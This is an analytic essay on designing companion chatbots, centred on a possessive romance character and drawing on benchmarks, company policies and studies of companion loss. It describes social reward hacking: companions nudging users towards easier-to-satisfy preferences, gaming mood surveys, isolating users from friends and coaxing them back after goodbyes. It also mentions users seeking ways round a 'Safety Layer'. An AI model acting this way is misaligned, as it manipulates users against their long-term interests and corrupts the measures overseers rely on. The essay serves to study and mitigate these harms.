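Kirk and colleagues explain most clearly why Heathcliff's reply might be a problem. They use "social reward hacking" to mean an AI's use of social cues to shape what a user wants in ways that raise a short-term score, such as conversation length, but harm her long-term well-being. They name three dilemmas, which concern a person's present and future interests, her autonomy, and the balance between AI companionship and human company. Heathcliff's reply involves all three. But the paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't settle how to weigh Saturday's party against a pleasant evening at home.

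*INTIMA*, a benchmark by Hugging Face researchers (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), is much more specific. The researchers drew on 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI to identify 31 testable behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They had language models write 368 messages that users showing these behaviours might send. One includes a thank-you to the chatbot and the line "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me." Another model then labels each reply for traits that reinforce companionship and traits that maintain boundaries.

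| Reinforces companionship | Maintains boundaries |
|---|---|
| Excessive agreement | Points the user towards other people |
| Human-like expressions of feeling | Says it can't replace a professional |
| Attempts to keep the user talking | Mentions its limits as a program |
| Claims to be better than human company | Declines to be treated as a person |

All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested, which were current in mid-2025, showed more reinforcing traits than boundary-keeping ones. Google's Gemma-3 leaned most toward reinforcing traits and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claims to be better than people were the rarest reinforcing trait, and the labelling model usually rated them as mild. The results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that models keep fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable. Claude did keep few boundaries with vulnerable users, but OpenAI's o3-mini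 kept relatively many.

INTIMA would be an awkward standard for a character chatbot. Heathcliff can't avoid human-like expressions of feeling, and he can't mention that he is a program without breaking character. The only boundary he could comfortably keep is pointing her towards other people, as in "Tell your friend what you have told me." The benchmark might also miss the possessive reply, "I keep count", because the isolation label applies only when a chatbot explicitly presents itself as superior to people. Kaffee and colleagues also didn't measure what happens to users, so a high boundary score doesn't show that anybody was better off.

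The labels relied on a single model as judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused them with three judges, which chose three different labels in only about 1.57% of cases. Random choices among low, medium and high would do so 22% of the time, so the labels seem reasonably consistent. But three models can make the same mistakes, and these three were applying the same definitions.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who describes it as a root-level section about keeping people connected, which means that neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI has also committed to training for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Both commitments would count against Heathcliff's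 reply if it kept someone at home, though OpenAI would decide which hours were "non-beneficial".

OpenAI has tested part of this. It defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts. After that work, the model's compliance with OpenAI's guidance on such cases rose from 50% to 97% in tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This is a large improvement in what the model writes, but the tests didn't track whether users went on to call a friend. The definition also depends on the user showing signs of unhealthy attachment. Joanna hasn't shown any yet, so a companion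 could keep reproaching her for some time before the definition applied.

Anthropic depends more on judgement. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, and says Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Heathcliff's reply clearly fails that standard, since people would soon stop spending evenings with a friend who kept a tally of them. Anthropic also uses sycophancy as a metric for its models, so outsiders can ask about something more definite than friendship.

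Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a model broke a rule about threats, but that rule won't help with the resignation letter. A model with good judgement might handle the letter well, but nobody could be sure of that in advance. The objective above therefore uses limits for a few kinds of pressure and leaves the rest to the weighted sum. Neither company wrote its document for an app with many possessive-heir characters, and both documents concern models, not app screens such as the message Character.AI shows people deleting their accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that model behaviour alone can't prevent every risk.

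### Measuring whether the user is better off

$B_T$ is easy to write down, but nobody knows its value until week $T$. If Joanna gets 100 replies a day, she gets 5,600 in eight weeks, and the developer ends up with a single number for all of them. The developer can't tell from that number whether the problem was the remark about Hanne or a good joke about the duke that kept Joanna up until two in the morning.

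The developer could get round this by comparing versions of the companion. Two large groups of users would each get a different version, and the developer would keep the one that did better after eight weeks. This avoids assigning credit to each reply, but it allows only about six rounds a year, and companies change their models more often than that. A faster method is to train a second model to predict the eight-week result from early signs, such as whether Joanna mentions going out. But the prediction would go wrong in the worrying case, where she has stopped mentioning her friends because Rafe goes cold when she does.

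Asking her directly is better, but she may not know. Help Net Security points out that people often can't report this kind of harm while it is happening. Questionnaires about the companion may also measure how pleasant it is. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes a scale for companionship with machines, tested on 467 active users and then another 249 people. Its two dimensions are a purposeful exchange that elevates both sides and a feeling of being in step and bonded. Someone who had stayed at home every Saturday for a year could score highly on both. Questions about the rest of her life, like the trial's questions about dropped plans, are harder to misread.

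When a model is trained to raise a measure, it may learn to do so without improving what the measure is meant to track. If the app asks about her mood, Rafe might learn to be especially tender just before the question appears. If it asks whether she is satisfied with her friendships, he could gradually persuade her to expect less of her friends. Kirk and colleagues count it as reward hacking when an AI nudges people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A company can also unintentionally inflate its average if users who felt miserable have deleted the app by week eight and don't answer the survey. Researchers would need to follow up with the people who left, and keep some questions out of training so that the model can't learn to raise the scores on them.

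Better measurement also requires knowing more about her. The ideal evidence would be a record of where she was on Saturday night, but to collect it, the company would have to monitor her evenings more closely than Rafe does. Such records might also end up with another owner, as the sale of Character.AI shows. It would be safer to ask a sample of volunteers a few questions each week, have independent researchers keep the answers, and give the company only the averages for each version.

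Somebody also has to decide what "better off" means. Clinicians can recognise untreated depression, but they have no special knowledge of how many parties a person should go to. OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society, since the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. Letting the user decide seems fairer, and Anthropic's test of what she would endorse on reflection roughly does that. But as Kirk and colleagues point out, a companion can change what its user wants. After a year of Rafe's remarks, Joanna might reflect carefully and conclude that she had never much liked Hanne.

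A partial answer is for the app to ask her, before the first ballroom scene, what she wants from the companion and what she would hate to lose. It could ask again every few months, outside the chat and not in Rafe's voice. If her answers changed, that alone wouldn't prove he was responsible, because people do fall out with friends and take up quieter lives. But it would be a reason to check whether the answers of users with a less possessive version had changed in the same way.

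She might also say at the start that she has seen enough of people and would like to spend the winter indoors with a difficult man. In that case, $B_T$ shouldn't count missed parties against Rafe. The three limits would still apply, because they restrict what he may do to keep her there. Her choosing to stay in every Saturday wouldn't break any of them.

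## Ways to keep dramatic characters and protect the user

Besides training the model, developers can protect Joanna from Rafe by changing when the app ends a story, how much Rafe knows about her life and who answers when she needs help. These changes could leave most of his dialogue as it is, and some restore things Brontë's readers had, such as an ending.

### Episodes that end

Suppose the app offered Rafe in episodes. Each would raise a question, such as whether he will challenge the duke, and answer it within 40 replies. The prompt would include a short plot outline alongside Rafe's description. After 30 replies, the software would add an instruction to bring the quarrel to its climax, and after 40 it would prompt the model for a closing scene and hide the text box. Joanna now stops only when she is tired or interrupted. With episodes, her usual 100 replies a day would bring her to an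 ending two or three times.

Voinea and colleagues give the main argument for such breaks, which is that the end of a chapter lets a reader think about the book, decide how she feels about it and get out of its mood. This fits most people's experience of novels, but the argument is philosophical, and they don't test it on chatbots.

An ending is also a good moment to update the character. If Rafe has learned about the imprisoned brother and apologised, the app can add a line about this to his description, and the next episode will start from there. The line could probably be short, since in the *ArcANE* tests a brief hint about a character's development was nearly enough for most models.

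Dividing the story into episodes doesn't help if each one ends on a cliffhanger. A company could end every episode with the "one more thing" from the farewell experiments, such as a letter from the dead brother on the doormat, and Joanna would never reach a good place to stop. The closing scene should therefore answer the question the episode raised without opening another, and the next episode shouldn't start automatically. These measures only give her a chance to stop, and she could still play five episodes in a row.

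Mateas and Stern's *Façade*, an older and short interactive drama about a quarrelling couple, suggests another change. Its conflict doesn't have to come from the user's own relationship. A writer could give Rafe a fictional fiancée to be jealous over, so that his jealousy need not involve Hanne. Joanna could take sides or make things worse. This wouldn't satisfy a user who wants to be the woman he is jealous over, and that may be a large part of his appeal.

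### A separate place for the story

An episode that ends after 40 replies could interrupt Joanna while she is describing her mother's operation. The app therefore needs to keep the story separate from ordinary conversation, for example by giving Rafe two modes, each with its own prompt.

| | Story | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt says about Rafe | His full description, including *possessive* | The same pride and humour, without the possessiveness |
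| What it says about Joanna | The character she plays | Whatever she has chosen to share about her life |
| Whom he may be jealous of | The duke, and anyone else in the plot | Nobody |
| How it stops | With a closing scene | When she says goodnight |

Memory should pass from the story to everyday conversation, but not back. Everyday Rafe can joke about the duke, but the Rafe in the ballroom never hears about Hanne. This is more reliable than telling a jealous character to leave the user's friends alone, because the character can't bring up a party that isn't in the model's prompt. Voinea and colleagues also recommend limiting memory, to discourage users from relying on the character.

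The separation fails as soon as Joanna types "can't stay long, it's Hanne's birthday" in the middle of a duel. It would also disappoint people who enjoy the mixture. Everyday Rafe is still a companion with no planned ending, and he could agree with every bad idea she has.

Live-action role-players, who act out their characters in person, also have to keep a story apart from their lives. Their safety practices include agreeing on limits beforehand, using stop words and debriefing afterwards. The limits would be the easiest part to copy. Before the first scene, the app could ask Joanna whether Rafe may be jealous of fictional rivals, of real friends or of nobody, with real friends off limits unless she adds them. This would give the app a preference that isn't recorded by Character.AI's form or a message count. But Joanna can only set limits for things she expects, and she might not think of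 her sister's wedding until Rafe is upset about it.

After a long or upsetting episode, the app could debrief the user by asking whether anything in the scene bothered her and whether it should happen again. It should ask in its own voice, not Rafe's, because she might spare his feelings. Debriefs work less well in an app than among players who meet in person, who can see that somebody has gone quiet. The app has only her answers, and she may tap "no" to get to the next episode.

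Character.AI made a much blunter separation when it replaced under-18s' open-ended chats with story tools, having first limited the chats to two hours a day. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists both steps among 30 occasions when platforms changed or withdrew companions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes the ban as much needed but reports that several users called it "absolute hell".

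Neither study was designed to evaluate the story tools, and anger at losing a character is weak evidence of whether the replacement is good for anyone. Teenagers who joined after the ban would be a cleaner test because they had no character to lose. Researchers would need to ask them about sleep, schoolwork and friends, since the number of stories they finish is only another measure of engagement. They would also need to find out how many of the teenagers who lost their chats moved to another app.

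### Stepping out of character

A stop word has to work on the software itself, because in a chat the model continues from "stop" as it would from any other line. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion to stop when he began saying sexual things over an imaginary dinner. He apologised and then did it again. Another complained that her companion turned every subject to sex, and he replied that this was part of his nature, an answer that was faithful to the character but didn't help her.

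A real stop command would end the scene, remove the unwanted behaviour from the character description and send the next message from the app instead of from Rafe. It would not affect the story until someone used it. But a user who has become frightened or very attached may not use it, so a developer might also want the app to detect when a conversation has moved from the story to her life.

That is hard to do accurately. As an invented example, suppose Joanna sends 100 messages a day and 5 of them concern real matters that Rafe shouldn't treat as plot. A detector catches 90% of those, or 4.5, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 95, or 4.75. More than half of its interruptions would then break into the story by mistake. If the false alarm rate were 1%, about one interruption in six would be a mistake. A simpler method is to ask the user. When a new name appears, the app could show a small note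 outside the chat, such as "Is Hanne someone you know?", and remember the answer.

How the system responds after detection matters as much as the detection itself. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, its companions began answering advances with a blunt "let's change the subject". Some users took this as rejection by a partner. Do and colleagues describe similar complaints about ChatGPT after OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to different models, which interrupted established exchanges.

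Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a reason such interruptions can backfire. Many users saw the companion and the platform as separate. When a reply sounded generic, they concluded that the platform had taken over and that the companion they loved was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer". They then asked each other how to get round the restriction. This is a particularly bad result for a romance, because the company takes on the role of the disapproving father who keeps the lovers apart.

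So Rafe should usually stay in character when Joanna mentions the party, and let her go in his own words. The app needs to break character only when staying in the story could mislead or endanger her, for instance if she sincerely asks whether he will suffer while she is away, or says she wants to hurt herself. It should then say plainly that the message comes from the app and explain why it is interrupting the story.

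Between these extremes, a developer could change Rafe's mood and leave the rest of him alone. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built characters that move between levels of warmth and dominance during a conversation. Each level has its own instructions to the model, and the software picks the next level from a mixture of four sets of probabilities:

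$$\delta = 0.1\,N_d + 0.5\,N_c + 0.3\,P_q + 0.1\,P_o$$

Here $\delta$ gives the probability of each possible next level. $N_d$ favours the character's default level and $N_c$ his current one. $P_q$ carries over earlier probabilities, and $P_o$ reflects how the user is behaving. The weights are those that Pielage and colleagues found natural for the character.

The mixture makes Rafe consistent, but half its weight goes to keeping him as he is. If he has gone cold over the duke and Joanna mentions the hospital, he will probably still be cold in his next reply. A companion would need a switch that overrides the mixture when the conversation turns to the user's real life.

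The method was also designed for a purpose that doesn't suit a companion. Pielage and colleagues wanted to help people in medical education practise calming somebody down, and a difficult character who softens when they handle him well is ideal for that. If Rafe worked the same way, Joanna would spend every evening practising how to manage him.

### Reminders, laws and the adult reader

Governments have started to make rules for companions too. Between them, California's SB 243, New York's companion law and China's rules, in force since July 2026, deal with disclosure, breaks and dependence. A disclosure tells somebody like Joanna that Rafe is software, which she knew when she downloaded him. A reminder to take a break could interrupt a habit, but because it is timed, it can arrive during a dull half-hour or the best scene of the week. Dependence is the closest to what might go wrong for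 her and the hardest to write a rule about, because the evidence is in how she spends her Saturdays.

A notice may not do much by itself. Voinea and colleagues want apps to remind users regularly that the character is fictional, but they acknowledge that trigger warnings, a related idea, may not work in some contexts and may even make people more anxious beforehand. That evidence concerns warnings about upsetting material, so it doesn't show whether a break reminder helps users stop chatting and go to bed. Voinea and colleagues also suggest showing users how often and how long they chat, as phones do with screen time, which would at least tell Joanna something she may not know.

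A company could test reminders fairly easily by randomly assigning adult volunteers to three groups. One group would get reminders during scenes, another would get the same reminders only at the end of an episode, and the third would get none. A month later, the company would ask everyone which plans they had kept. If the end-of-episode reminders worked as well as the ones during scenes, there would be no reason to interrupt scenes.

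Adults who chose a dark romance can fairly complain about interruptions. One person quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues was tired of "the bot slipping my ai partners out of character". A reader of *Wuthering Heights* would be just as annoyed if the publisher printed a helpline number under each of Heathcliff's speeches. She bought the book for the speeches, and if she can tell a story from her life, it is insulting to treat her as if she can't.

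This objection is much stronger against interruptions in the middle of a scene than against most of the other designs. A chapter break doesn't spoil Heathcliff, and neither does a setting that keeps Hanne out of the ballroom, if Joanna can change it. An adult should be able to turn off break reminders and ask for a longer episode, and she could even add a real friend to the list of rivals if she finds that funny. The app should still step in if she seems to be in danger. It will sometimes be wrong and ruin a good death scene, which seems worth accepting, but a developer should count how often it happens.

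### Letting the user leave

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let people leave, and suggest that a companion could show how to accept the end of a relationship gracefully. When a user says goodnight, this means the companion replies once, without ending on a question, and then sends nothing more, including notifications.

Even this simple rule is sometimes hard to apply. When one of their participants left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. Chen and Hiniker count this as coaxing him back. It is very close to "I'll want to hear about the cake", which Rafe could say to Joanna without breaking any of the three limits. Said once, before a birthday party, it is what a friend would say. But if he says something like it after every goodbye, she is expected back every evening. A developer can't judge this from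 one line, but can easily measure what share of farewells contain an invitation to return.

Users should be able to leave for good without talking to Rafe. A button in the settings could close the account in plain language and offer a last scene only to those who want one. In that scene, he could be sad and stand at the window as her carriage leaves, as long as he doesn't ask her to turn round. Some users may feel insulted that a possessive man gives up so quietly, and others may be so moved that they stay.

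The app should also make it easy to stay away. One user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues followed rules against going back, sending "one last message" and looking for a replacement character. A single email saying that Rafe was thinking of her could undo weeks of staying away.

A user who says she is leaving everyone for good may be thinking of suicide, so the app should step out of character rather than reply with a graceful farewell. A company could use this exception as an excuse to question every departure, but the app can respond to signs of danger without treating the wish to delete an account as one.

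### Losing a companion and finishing a story

Endings can hurt users, although everything above assumes they are good for them. The best-known examples are product changes. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes in a later study, described in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Erotic role-play removed, February 2023 | GPT-5 introduced, August 2025 |
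| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that the study also included seven surveys with 1,452 participants, and that more posts asked for the old version back after the changes than before. Replika users who had signed up before February 2023 got the old version back that March.

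The rise was 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, which fits Replika's focus on intimate relationships. OpenAI had also publicised its change in advance, but two cases are too few to show how much that helped. The figures count posts, so one upset user may be counted ten times, and people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. De Freitas expects the average user to react in the same direction but less strongly. The study included no clinical assessments, so a post containing the word "depressed" isn't a diagnosis.

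Do and colleagues studied more changes with better controls. They had usable data for 19 of their 30 changes, with about 7.1 million posts and comments from communities devoted to the products. They compared each community with its own earlier trend, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other influences at the time. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase. An automatic classifier labelled all the posts.

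Designers can learn more from the differences between the events. Changes that took away something people relied on to keep the relationship going had worse immediate effects on loneliness, stress, depression and suicidal expression. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model. Companies offered none in 22 of the 30 cases. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but nineteen events are too few to rule out a benefit. In an experiment by Kim and others, cited by Do and colleagues, warning users before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached users.

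The company imposed each of these losses on a date it chose, and nothing in the plot led up to them. If Joanna decided in March that she and Rafe would finish their story in April, she would know what was ending and why, and could write the last scene herself. She might still cry, as people do over novels.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer some evidence that it helps when users choose to end the relationship themselves. They searched 307,717 posts for discussions of losing or leaving a companion and closely read about 800. People who ended things themselves tended to write about it as finished, while those who thought a company's change could be reversed often kept trying to repair the companion. One user left to begin a gender transition that the companion had given them the confidence to start. But people who choose to leave may already be more ready to go, and the paper's summary table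 lists repeated attempts to fix things as a frequent response even to endings that users chose. One married man, who had played a prince protected by a female knight, deleted the app because it was taking up so much of his time and thoughts, and wrote that he felt empty.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also drew prototypes of planned endings, in which the companion is a small cloud that users expect to drift away. In one, the cloud tells the user that their connection has a beginning, a middle and an end. In another, the app suggests ending the connection after the user does something difficult with real people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety.

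The prototypes illustrate ideas and aren't tested products, and the second one would backfire badly with Rafe. Joanna would go to Hanne's party and come home pleased with herself, and the app would then propose that she and Rafe say goodbye. She would learn that having friends means losing Rafe, which is roughly what he had been telling her all along. A planned ending should be triggered by the plot or a date she chose, never by good news about her life.

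Joanna will probably want to keep something afterwards, and the results on practical help suggest that she should be able to. But one user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' data kept archives of conversations, letters and memories, and loaded them into one new chatbot after another, knowing that each copy would fail. The user called it a cycle of pain and couldn't stop. A developer could therefore give Joanna the finished story as a book, with the duke, the dock strike and the last scene in order. The book would have an ending, and although she could still use it to create a new Rafe if she were determined, she would have to do that herself.
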